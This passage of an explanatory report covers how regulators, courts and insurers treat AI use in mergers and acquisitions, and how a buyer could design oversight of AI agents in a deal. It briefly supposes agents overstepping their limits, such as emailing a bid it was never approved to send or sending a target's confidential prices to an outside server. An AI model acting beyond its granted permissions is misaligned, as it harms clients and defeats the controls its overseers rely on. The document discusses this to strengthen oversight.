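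US bank examiners are asking about AI anyway. In June, unnamed sources said the subject came up in every bank examination and that examiners were relying on existing guidance, including guidance on model risk, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October the agencies were asking whether people remained involved in key decisions and how banks could shut down autonomous systems. Most of the reported questions concern lending, cybersecurity and customer checks, not merger advice.

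In April the agencies promised a formal request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". There is no sign that they had issued it by early December 2026. The FDIC has published its own request, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* shows that it concerns examinations of banks' information technology. The OCC has said in a report that banks "may consider expanding their use" of generative AI and agents for material financial decisions, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). In the same report, the OCC warned that methods for validating such systems are still evolving.

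### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for the agency's examiners. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's name for artificial intelligence. The framework mainly covers generative AI and agents, which SR 26-2 leaves out. It creates no new duties, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

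Its main principle is that controls should get stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology. The OCC's example is a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. An illustrative scale runs from Tier 4, for tools that people fully control and that expose no sensitive data, to Tier 1, for critical uses with considerable autonomy. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) places real-time credit decisions in Tier 1 and AI-assisted loan underwriting in Tier 2. An agent that drafts Brook's valuation would probably belong in a stricter tier than Tier 4, even if a banker approved every step, because it handles confidential data and informs a purchase that is very hard to reverse.

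According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the OCC also says that meaningful human oversight requires a reviewer with the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt what the system does, and that clicking a button to approve it may not be enough. Green similarly objects to policies that rely on a human check when no one has asked whether it works. The analyst with two hours to check 40 sheets would lack the capacity, even if she were well qualified.

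Banks may also write down, in testable terms, what each agent is allowed to do. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that, in the OCC's view, anything an agent does beyond those limits can count as a control failure, even if the result looks sensible. If Alder's bank approved an agent only for building spreadsheets and it emailed a bid to Brook's family, that would be a failure even if the price was right.

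The OCC's framework covers national banks, federal savings associations and federal branches of foreign banks, as the law firm Jones Day notes in *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). It mentions market activities, but a banking group's merger advisers usually work for a broker-dealer that the OCC does not supervise. Mayer Brown expects the framework to influence the AI policies of bank holding companies and their other subsidiaries, and it would most likely reach deal teams through those policies.

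### British banks

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out five principles in its supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). They cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. The statement took effect on 17 May 2024, according to Deloitte's *From Principle to Practice*.

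It applies to British banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. It does not apply to British branches of foreign banks, although the PRA suggests they may find it useful. A New York bank's London branch could therefore value Brook without being subject to the statement, while the bank's British subsidiary might be subject to it.

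SS1/23 covers firms that have permission to use capital models, but its principles seem to apply to those firms' other models too. A guest author in UK Finance's *Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) SS1/23* reports that Bank of England officials confirmed this. The PRA's definition of a model includes methods whose output is in words, and it doesn't exclude generative AI. SS1/23 is therefore more likely than SR 26-2 to cover an AI agent that values companies. It sets out what the supervisor expects and is not a binding rule, but a bank that ignores it may have trouble showing that it meets the binding rules on risk management.

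The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms behave, published examples of good and poor AI practice in October 2026. It expects human oversight, clear triggers for escalating problems, and senior managers who are personally accountable for AI systems, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The poor examples included firms that added governance only after deploying AI. The FCA's examples may not apply to a small firm advising on Brook, because British law exempts advice on many sales of whole companies from financial regulation.

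*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than approving each step. This makes sense for an agent that takes thousands of small steps, since nobody could approve them all carefully. But accountability works mostly through fear of later consequences. It gives the head of Alder's deal team a reason to check Brook's valuation properly, but it cannot recover the money if he doesn't.

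### US broker-dealers

The rules that apply most directly to American merger advice come from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates broker-dealers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel firms and individuals who break its rules.

Rule 3110 requires each firm to run a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's own rules. The firm must write down its procedures and name the people responsible for them. A registered principal, a supervisor who has passed the relevant FINRA examinations, must review all transactions in the firm's investment banking business and record the review in writing. The firm must also review messages about that business. FINRA reminded firms in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology.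 If an analyst at Alder's bank uses an agent, the bank must supervise that work.

Rule 3110 is meant to ensure lawful conduct, not accurate valuations. A principal can approve the Brook transaction without recalculating the terminal value, and a firm does not break the rule just because its growth forecast proves wrong. The firm would be in a weaker position if its procedures let AI agents send client documents to outside servers and nobody was responsible for stopping them.

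Rule 5150 covers fairness opinions. When a bank knows or has reason to know that public shareholders will see its opinion or a description of it, it must disclose:

- any fee that depends on the deal closing
- material business relationships with either side in the past two years
- whether it independently verified the company's information behind the opinion
- whether a fairness committee approved the opinion
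- whether the opinion covers the fairness of what insiders will receive compared with public shareholders

The bank must say whether it verified the information, but it does not have to verify it or reveal that an AI agent built the model. Alder's shareholders may never see the opinion in a cash purchase on which they do not vote, so these disclosures might not apply.

The rule's requirements for internal procedures may matter more for AI. A firm that issues fairness opinions must have a written process for deciding whether the valuation analyses are appropriate. If it uses a fairness committee, people outside the deal team must take part in the review and approval. This review is a natural point to ask who checked the agent's formulas and what earlier versions of the valuation there were, though the rule doesn't require the committee to ask either question.

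In its annual oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, FINRA warns that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority, take steps that are hard to trace, or lack specialist knowledge. It suggests that firms consider where a person should intervene, track what agents do and limit their access to systems and data. For generative AI more broadly, it suggests keeping logs of prompts, outputs and the model version used. The report is guidance and creates no new duties.

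Since March 2023, a federal exemption has let brokers arrange sales of some private companies without registering as broker-dealers. The company must have yearly revenue below $250 million or earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation below $25 million, and other conditions apply. Brook's revenue is $150 million, so the family could hire an unregistered broker to sell it, and neither FINRA rule would apply to that broker.

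### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has binding requirements for human oversight, but only for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, the system's provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
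- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely

Article 26 also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Violations can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Company valuation and merger advice are not on the list. The entry on creditworthiness covers individuals, so it does not apply to assessing whether Brook can repay a loan. The entry on justice covers AI that helps courts and similar bodies, so it does not apply to a law firm's search for termination rights.

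Other uses of AI around a deal can be high-risk. If Alder used AI to score Brook's German employees to help decide whom to dismiss after closing, the entry on employment would probably apply. The entry on creditworthiness would probably apply if a lender used AI to decide whether a member of the family could personally guarantee a loan. The same software could therefore be high-risk when used to rank employees but not when used to value their employer.

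The requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as certain machinery. The European Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas, so applying Article 14 to ordinary merger valuations would probably require amending the Act again.

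A bank can still use Article 14 as a checklist. The article focuses on individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights, which explains why the Act leaves out valuations. An overpriced purchase mainly harms shareholders, who have other legal protections, though Brook's employees may also suffer if Alder cuts jobs to recover the money.

### Valuers and lawyers

Independent valuers may value Brook's factory, its patents or the whole business. Many follow the International Valuation Standards, whose current edition took effect on 31 January 2025. The chapter on models, IVS 105, says that no model can produce a compliant valuation unless a valuer applies professional judgement, so even an accurate automated valuation cannot comply by itself.

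The valuer must also make sure that the model suits the purpose of the valuation, and keep records supporting the choice. This is hard with a language model, since nobody can fully explain how it arrives at a discount rate. It is easier if the valuer treats the workbook as the model and the agent as a tool for building it, because she can then trace the formulas and give her own reasons for the 9% rate. If she accepted the agent's rate and asked it to write the reasons, she would not be applying much judgement.

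The standards become binding when a law, a professional body or a contract requires them. The organisation that publishes them cannot punish anyone for ignoring them. Investment banks do not usually follow them when advising on a bid, but Alder could require a separate valuer to do so when it hires one.

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), a professional body based in London, requires its members to follow the international standards for most valuations. Its binding standard on the responsible use of AI took effect on 9 March 2026 and applies when AI materially affects a member's service. Firms must assess whether AI is suitable for the task, investigate the tools they buy and keep a register of risks. A qualified member must judge whether an output is reliable and put the reasons in writing. Firms must tell clients in writing and in advance when and for what purpose they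 will use AI.

RICS allows firms to check random samples when a system produces too many outputs to check individually. But a small sample is weak evidence that the system is reliable. If a firm checked 60 automated valuations and found no faults, the true fault rate could still be about 5%.

RICS can discipline members and the firms it regulates anywhere in the world, but it has no power over an investment bank that is not a member. If a RICS valuer prices Brook's factory, which could easily be less than half of the $200 million, and an investment bank prices the business, Alder is entitled to know about the valuer's use of AI but may have to ask the bank whether it used AI too.

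Lawyers have binding duties of competence and confidentiality. In Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), the American Bar Association explains how its model rules apply to generative AI. Lawyers should understand a tool's limits and check its output as carefully as the task requires. They also need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from users' input. The opinion is guidance, but the states have adopted versions of the underlying rules and can discipline lawyers who break them.

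### Binding rules, guidance and gaps

None of these financial and professional rules covers Alder's own finance staff. Alder makes factory equipment, so bank examiners, FINRA and RICS don't oversee how its deal team uses an agent. The main constraint on that work is the directors' duty to inform themselves before they vote.

| Rule or subject | Whom it covers | Status in early December 2026 | Does it reach deal work? |
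|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 3110 | US broker-dealers | Binding | Yes, including work done with AI |
| FINRA Rule 5150 | US broker-dealers that issue fairness opinions | Binding | Yes, but the disclosures depend on whether public shareholders will see the opinion |
| RICS standard on AI | RICS members and regulated firms | Binding through membership | Yes, when they value a business or its assets |
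| International Valuation Standards | Valuers who must follow them under a law, professional rules or a contract | Binding only in those cases | Yes, but banks advising on a bid seldom use them |
| Lawyers' duties of competence and confidentiality | US lawyers | Binding; the opinion on AI is guidance | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and users of high-risk AI | Binding from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | Not valuation or merger advice, but some decisions about employees |
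| SS1/23 | British firms with approved capital models | Supervisory expectation | Probably, if the firm treats the valuation tool as a model |
| SR 26-2 | US banks, mainly above $30 billion in assets | Guidance | Perhaps for complex workbooks, not for generative AI or agents |
| OCC framework | Examiners of national banks and other OCC-supervised institutions | Guidance | Mostly indirectly, through a group's AI policies |
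| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | US broker-dealers | Guidance | Yes |
| FCA examples of AI practice | British financial firms | Guidance | Only if the adviser's work is regulated |
| Minimum accuracy for an AI valuation | Nobody | No specific rule | Gap |
| Telling a board that an agent built the bank's model | Nobody, apart from professionals with their own disclosure duties | No specific rule | Gap |
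| Measuring how many errors a bank's reviewers catch | Nobody | No specific rule | Gap |
| AI use by a non-financial buyer's own deal team | Nobody | No specific rule, only general law and directors' duties | Gap |

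## Who bears the loss when AI-assisted analysis is wrong?

Who pays when a deal goes wrong depends mostly on contracts, negligence law and insurance; few of the rules for banks, valuers and lawyers settle it. Suppose Alder's law firm runs an AI tool over the 2,000 contracts in Brook's data room. The tool misses a clause that lets Brook's main customer end its contract if the family sells. That customer accounts for $30 million of Brook's $150 million in yearly sales. A junior lawyer checks a sample of the results, but the sample doesn't include this contract. Alder pays $200 million for a business worth only $150 million with that clause in force, and the customer leaves four months after closing.

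Alder has overpaid the family for Brook by $50 million. Floris Mertens and Maarten Herbosch, two legal researchers in Belgium, examined how German, French, Belgian, British and American law would treat losses like this. In *Who Bears the Risk of AI Use in Mergers & Acquisitions?*, a summary of their paper on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they conclude that the buyer's shareholders bear the risks of using AI. Alder's shareholders will bear the whole $50 million unless Alder can recover some of it from the software supplier, its advisers, the family or an insurer.

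### The software supplier

The law firm holds the licence for the tool, so Alder has no contract with the supplier. Courts in England, Germany and the United States rarely hold a company liable for purely financial losses suffered by someone it has no contract with. The EU's new product liability rules cover software, but they apply only to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and compensate only individuals.

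Alder would have a contract claim if it had bought the licence itself. However, software terms commonly disclaim any promise of accuracy, exclude lost profits and cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. If Alder paid $120,000 a year, such a cap would limit its recovery to about 0.24% of its loss.

Mertens and Herbosch say that an explicit promise about performance would help the customer. Because all AI tools can make mistakes, liability is hard to establish without such a promise unless the supplier broke a regulatory standard or sold a tool wholly unfit for its stated use. Even a promise might not help Alder. If the supplier guaranteed that its tool would find 95% of termination clauses and Brook's contracts contained 100, the tool could miss the main customer's clause and still meet the guarantee.

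### The law firm

Alder has a better claim against its law firm. It would have to prove that the firm was negligent, that this caused the loss, and how large the loss was. Lawyers usually owe reasonable efforts, not perfect results, so a missed clause does not by itself prove negligence. A court would compare the firm's work with what a competent firm would have done.

Who bears the loss is changing as firms adopt AI. Mertens and Herbosch think the standard of care may grow to include choosing suitable tools, training staff and supervising the work. They also cite a Canadian case in which a court reduced a lawyer's fee because AI could have done the work more efficiently. A firm could therefore face criticism for refusing to use AI as well as for using it badly.

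Insurers examine a buyer's due diligence before they insure a deal, so the checks they accept are some evidence of normal practice. *Utilising AI in Due Diligence for W&I insurance*, by the insurance broker Marsh, describes a process that insurers generally support. Lawyers read the standard template themselves, set the AI tool to report every contract that departs from it, and check a sample of the output. If they find errors, they enlarge the sample, and if the tool's settings caused the errors, they correct the settings and rerun the whole review. In one purchase of rented homes, insurers accepted human checks on 1% of about 10,000 tenancy agreements.

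Alder's law firm could cite that purchase in its defence, but the comparison is weak. Even if the lawyers found no mistakes in those 100 agreements, the tool could have misread up to about 3% of all the agreements, or 300. That may be tolerable when each agreement concerns one home. Brook's contracts vary much more in wording and value, and one customer provided a fifth of its sales. A court could well decide that any competent firm would have had a lawyer read that customer's contract, whatever software it used.

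The firm would also dispute that its mistake caused the loss, which it could do if emails showed that Alder's management would have paid $200 million even knowing about the clause. The firm could also say that Alder was partly at fault, because its finance staff knew how important the customer was and never asked to see the contract. Many courts reduce damages for this, so if a judge put a quarter of the blame on Alder, it could recover at most $37.5 million.

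Much depends on the engagement letter, the contract between an adviser and its client. If Alder agreed to a cheaper review in which lawyers read only a sample, the firm may have done exactly what it promised. The letter may also cap the firm's liability. American ethics rules generally forbid lawyers to limit malpractice claims in advance unless the client has a separate lawyer for that agreement, but English firms have more freedom. Alder must also be entitled to rely on the report. If the family's lawyers had written it for all the bidders, Alder would normally need their written agreement.

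### The bank and *RBC v. Jervis*

Alder's bank based its valuation on the sales forecast and the lawyers' findings, without reading the contracts itself. Its engagement letter probably lets it assume that such information is accurate. These letters also commonly make the client cover the bank's costs if other people sue over the deal, unless the bank was grossly negligent or acted in bad faith. If Alder's shareholders sued the bank, Alder might have to pay for the bank's defence.

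Banks face greater legal risk when they mislead a board. In 2011 RBC Capital Markets, the investment bank of Royal Bank of Canada, advised the American ambulance company Rural/Metro on its sale to the private equity firm Warburg Pincus. According to Potter Anderson & Corroon's *Aiding and Abetting Liability in Mergers and Acquisitions* (2016), RBC hoped to earn up to $60 million, only $5 million of it for advice. The rest would come from financing the buyers of Rural/Metro and of its main rival's parent company, which was also for sale. RBC timed the two sales to run together, which made it harder for some bidders to make an offer for Rural/Metro. RBC did not tell Rural/Metro's board that this timing helped it win financing work.

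The day before the board met to consider the final offer, RBC changed its valuation to make Warburg's offer of $17.25 a share look better. Among other things, it stopped adding one-off costs back to Rural/Metro's earnings, which lowered the earnings figure from $76.8 million to $69.8 million. If companies like this sell for eight times earnings, that change alone takes $56 million off the value. The directors, who did not know about the changes, received their first written valuation at 9.42 p.m. for a meeting at 11 p.m. They approved the sale after midnight.

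In 2015 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a ruling that RBC had aided and abetted a breach of duty by the directors of Rural/Metro, whom it advised. RBC had to pay $75.8 million, which was 83% of the shareholders' $91.3 million loss. The directors had settled before trial. Rural/Metro's charter waived their liability for carelessness, but the waiver did not cover RBC.

This ruling wouldn't help Alder recover money for the missed clause. An adviser is liable for aiding and abetting only if it takes part in the directors' breach knowingly or with reckless indifference, and even gross negligence is not enough. Alder's bank did not know the clause existed. A bank's position would be much closer to RBC's if it reran an AI agent until the valuation supported the price management wanted, then hid the earlier versions from the board.

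### Deloitte's partial refund

Advisers can settle claims privately, so public examples involving AI are rare. One well-documented case comes from outside dealmaking. In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the department's rules and software for penalising welfare recipients. The 237-page report, published in July 2025, cited academic works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, describes how a university researcher, Chris Rudge, noticed the errors when he read that a colleague had written a book he had never heard of.

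Deloitte's staff used AI at the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and complete and format the citations. In a letter of 2 September, Deloitte (2025) said staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but not all. In an apology six weeks later, Deloitte accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The second account is more damaging because missing errors during a review is easier to excuse than failing to review the work properly.

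Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of about A$440,000, or 22%, over errors in a report, according to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). A Greens senator wanted a full refund. Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations. In November, Fortune (2025) reported similar allegations about a Deloitte report for a government in Canada.

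A refund returns part of the adviser's fee, and that fee is usually tiny compared with the loss bad advice can cause. If Alder's law firm charged $1 million and refunded 22%, Alder would get back $220,000. A court could award far more, but only if Alder proved negligence. The Australian case doesn't show how such a claim would end, because the dispute was about the quality of the report, not a resulting loss. Deloitte's apology carries a notice that a scheme under Australian professional standards law limits the firm's liability.

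### The family that sold Brook

Alder's purchase contract probably contains a representation that no important customer can leave because of the sale, except those listed in an attached disclosure schedule. If the family left the main customer off the schedule, the representation was false, and Alder may have a claim even though its own tool should have found the clause.

If the family did list the customer, Alder has no claim. Many British contracts also treat everything in the data room as disclosed, provided the documents make the problem clear enough. Any clause the AI tool overlooked must have been in an uploaded document, so under such a contract the family would have a good defence.

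The contract can also limit a valid claim. If it caps the family's liability at 10% of the price and gives Alder 18 months to claim, Alder would recover at most $20 million. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Due Diligence Applications Need Rigorous Human Oversight* (2026) warns that poorly checked AI diligence could lead to claims for fraud and breach of representations after closing. But a mistake by the buyer's own software does not give the buyer a claim against the seller unless the seller said something false or hid something it had to disclose.

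Many contracts also contain a non-reliance clause, in which the buyer confirms that it relied only on statements in the contract. Suppose a chatbot in Brook's data room wrongly told Alder that no customer could leave. Mertens and Herbosch think a buyer has a better case when the seller's AI supplied the false information, but a non-reliance clause would often defeat that case. Liability for deliberate lies is harder to exclude. Under a 2006 Delaware ruling, *ABRY Partners v. F&W Acquisition*, a seller cannot use a contract to escape liability for lying in the contract's own representations, though a buyer can still give up claims about lies told elsewhere.

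### Why a mistake rarely undoes a deal

Alder might prefer to hand Brook back and recover its $200 million. The law sometimes lets a party cancel a contract it entered because of a mistake, but in many countries the mistake has to be excusable, as Mertens and Herbosch explain. A buyer that knowingly relied on an imperfect tool would find that hard to argue. France's Civil Code also rules out cancellation for a mistake about value alone. American courts can leave the risk with a party that knew its information was incomplete and went ahead.

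The purchase contract gives courts another reason to refuse to cancel the sale. Alder and the family decided who would bear the risk of unknown facts when they negotiated the representations, the cap and the deadline for claims. A judge who cancelled the sale would replace that bargain with a different one.

### Insurance for the buyer

Alder can buy representation and warranty insurance (called warranty and indemnity, or W&I, insurance in Britain), which pays when one of the family's representations in the purchase contract proves false. Sellers in insured deals often accept little or no liability. Suppose Alder's policy pays up to $20 million after Alder bears the first $1 million of a loss. The insurer should pay $20 million if the family wrongly left the main customer off the schedule. If the family listed it, no representation was false and the policy pays nothing, however bad the AI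 review was.

The quality of the review matters earlier, when the insurer decides what to cover. In a timetable described by the law firm Paul Hastings, the insurer sends follow-up questions at least a week before signing and may discuss the findings in a call a few days later. Marsh reports that insurers accept AI-assisted diligence if it has suitable human review and the law firm stands behind the result, but will not support purely AI-generated work. They also plan to ask more about who uses AI and how. An insurer that disliked the answers could exclude Brook's customer contracts from the policy.

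Insurers also worry about AI that the target company develops or uses. Fasken's *When AI meets RWI in M&A* (2026) expects them to scrutinise it more closely and says cover may narrow. Buyers would then have to ask sellers to promise compensation for particular AI risks, perhaps with part of the price held in escrow (by a neutral third party) until the risk has passed. This should matter little for a pump maker, but a badly drafted exclusion could extend to Brook's ordinary software, or to losses connected with the tool that Alder's own lawyers used.

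Outsiders can't easily tell how readily these insurers pay, because most disputes end in settlements or private arbitration. Stewarts, a law firm that advises policyholders, says that insurers are taking increasingly firm positions, but a broker quoted in Claims Magazine (2026) describes "hugely positive claims outcomes" in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Both the firm and the broker benefit from their own version.

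### Insurance for the advisers

Alder's claim against its law firm is worth little if the firm cannot pay. Professional liability insurance usually covers such claims, but some insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI. In 2025 the American insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for its professional, directors' and fiduciary liability policies. The wording, printed in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, removes cover for any claim arising from the actual or alleged use of AI by any person or entity. If the law firm's policy had this exclusion, the insurer could refuse to pay for the missed clause even if the lawyers' poor sampling was mostly to blame.

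In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced other exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These matter less to dealmakers because general liability policies cover injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation, rather than bad professional advice. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that it was still unclear how many insurers would adopt the new exclusions, and that no leading court case had shown how judges would interpret AI exclusions. A lawyer interviewed for the article expects professional liability and directors' policies to produce some of the first disputes.

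Older policies may still cover AI errors because they do not mention them. Some insurers sell dedicated AI cover. National Law Review mentions products from Munich Re and from the start-up Armilla, which works with the Lloyd's insurance market in London. Ross (2026) describes Testudo, another start-up backed by Lloyd's.

### Does the loss stay with Alder's shareholders?

The table applies the invented terms above and ignores legal costs.

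| What happened | Who pays | Alder recovers | Left with Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The family disclosed the clause, and the law firm's review was reasonable | Nobody | $0 | $50 million |
| The family wrongly left the clause out | The insurer or, without insurance, the family | $20 million | $30 million |
| The family disclosed the clause, the law firm was negligent, and Alder was a quarter to blame | The law firm, if it can | $37.5 million | $12.5 million |

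Mertens and Herbosch are therefore right that the loss starts with the shareholders, and it stays with them unless Alder proves that somebody else broke a promise or a duty. The shareholders can't expect much from Alder's directors, because charter waivers usually protect directors from paying for carelessness. But the conclusion may be too pessimistic for this example, because nobody read the contract of a customer that provided a fifth of Brook's sales. That gives Alder a serious claim against its law firm, although a settlement might bring in much less than $37.5 million.

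Mertens and Herbosch think existing duties are enough, and they do not call for new regulation. Alder chose its advisers and could have paid for a fuller review or bought more insurance. Its shareholders can also spread their money over many companies. But the law firm could test the tool far more easily than any shareholder, and it has less reason to do so if its engagement letter leaves most of the loss with the client.

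### Moral crumple zones and junior staff

The person blamed for a wrong analysis may not be the one who bears the financial loss. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents in which people blamed the nearest human operator for the failure of a system the operator barely controlled. The operator serves as a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame and protecting the technology's reputation much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

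One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that helped cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored repeated problems with the plant's filters. Another of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the plane. American news reports focused on the pilots, although two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. Airbus already knew that the sensors could freeze and had begun to replace them.

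Like these operators, the junior lawyer who checked the sample for Alder could easily be blamed by the firm for the missed clause, because she was the last person to look at the tool's output. Green warned about this shift of blame to reviewers.

The comparison fits legal liability less well, because Alder would normally sue the firm, and the firm or its insurer would pay. Elish says she is writing about blame, not legal liability, and expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. A bad acquisition also tends to come to light slowly, and logs may show who set up the AI review. In the Australian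 case, Deloitte's chief executive apologised on behalf of the firm and did not publicly blame a junior employee.

The idea probably fits best inside a firm, where partners decide in private whom to promote or dismiss. Even there, the junior lawyer's share of the blame depends on how much she could have done. She deserves some of it if she had time to open the main customer's contract and chose not to, but very little if she had two hours and a list of contracts that someone else had drawn up.

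Senior staff may also have little control over the analysis. manda.be's *AI makes deals go faster, but this creates a significant risk*, a summary of an article by Killian McCarthy, argues that AI shortens deal preparation but doesn't make the judgements easier, so senior people have to make critical decisions under greater time pressure. A partner who signs a report on 2,000 contracts after one evening's reading may have had hardly more control over it than the junior lawyer did.

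## What would adequate oversight of one deal look like?

A buyer has to design good checks before the work starts, because it is too late once a partner has one evening left to read a report. Suppose that Alder, some years after buying Brook, wants to buy Cedar Controls, which makes factory control systems. The private equity fund that owns Cedar is auctioning it, with final bids due in six weeks. Alder expects to pay about $2 billion, or 12.5 times Cedar's yearly EBITDA of $160 million. At that multiple, an $8 million mistake in EBITDA changes the price by $100 million.

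Alder puts its head of internal audit in charge of oversight. Her bonus does not depend on the deal, and she reports to the chair of the board's audit committee, not to the executives who want to buy Cedar.

### Rank each use of AI by the harm an error could do

The audit head first lists every use of AI in the deal, including uses by Alder's bank and law firm. A memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) describes ten such uses, from market research to managing signature pages. The list should also include directors' own AI tools. In a survey of 104 directors of American listed companies, 82% had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, according to Thompson Coburn's *Directors’ Use of AI is Outpacing Governance* (2026).

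| Use of AI | A serious error | Possible harm | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation and merger model | Counts a one-off $8 million profit as permanent | Alder overpays by $100 million | High |
| Contract search | Misses a large customer's right to leave | Alder loses the customer after closing | High |
| Agent working in the data room | Sends Cedar's prices to an outside server | Alder breaks the NDA and cannot undo it | High |
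| Summary for the board | Leaves out a lawyer's warning | Directors vote without knowing of it | High |
| Draft of the purchase contract | Sets the wrong limit on the seller's liability | Large, but lawyers on both sides read every line | Medium |
| Closing checklist | Omits a task | Usually a delay | Low |

An output's rank depends on where it ends up. An invented growth rate for Cedar's market does little harm in an early presentation that nobody uses again, but it could cost Alder tens of millions if an analyst copies it into the valuation. The audit head should therefore rank research that feeds the valuation as high as the valuation itself.

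### Limit what agents may read, change and send

Each agent gets only the permissions its task requires. The agent that searches Cedar's contracts can read the data room but has no email or web access. The agent that builds the valuation can write to a draft workbook but not to the version a reviewer has approved. No agent can send anything outside Alder. A named person sends each message after looking at the text, the attachments and the recipient.

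Alder's IT security staff should test these limits with harmless files before anyone loads Cedar's documents. They might ask the contract agent to email a file to an outside address and check that the attempt fails. As with Brook, Alder's lawyers must also confirm that the NDA allows the tool. The law firm Spencer Fane gives similar advice to banks that buy other banks, and adds that a bank isn't ready to rely on a platform if it can't explain the platform's data handling to its examiners.

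### Name one owner for each output

Every important output needs one person who can explain it without opening the AI tool. The owner of the valuation should be a senior banker with the standing to reject a growth rate that management likes. In the legal work, the junior lawyer checks each clause first. According to the National Law Review article, the senior associate then looks for drafting details that the tool missed, and the partner makes sure the negotiating strategy rests on correct facts.

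Owners also need enough time. If the bank expects a proper check of the valuation to take 30 hours, it should reserve 30 hours of somebody's week before the agent starts work.

### Why a second reviewer must be independent

People are poor judges of their own work, so someone other than the person responsible for the valuation has to check it. Suppose the valuation contains 100 errors and each of two reviewers catches 70%. If their misses are independent, the second will catch 21 of the 30 errors the first missed, leaving 9. If the same AI explanation misled both reviewers, they may miss the same 30, and the second review would catch no further errors.

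Most pairs of reviewers fall between these extremes. If each reviewer misses a share m of the errors, and r is the correlation between their misses:

Share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m = 0.3, the share is 9% when r is 0, 19.5% when r is 0.5 and 30% when r is 1.

An AI explanation can also lower the share of errors each reviewer catches. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge AI answers about science news articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had its three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an AI-written explanation. The last two columns below are calculated from the published averages.

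| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Errors caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | about 40% | about 2% |

If both of Alder's reviewers caught only 40% of the errors and missed the same ones, 60% would remain. The experiment tested explanations under unfavourable conditions, because the researchers told the AI to justify every answer, right or wrong. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people relied on wrong advice no more with explanations built on extracts from the evidence than with no explanation. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that showing people the evidence without the AI's verdict helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Alder's reviewers should therefore get the source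 passages first, and the agent's reasoning only after they have written down their own finding. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people did best with the full text when an answer combined several parts of a document.

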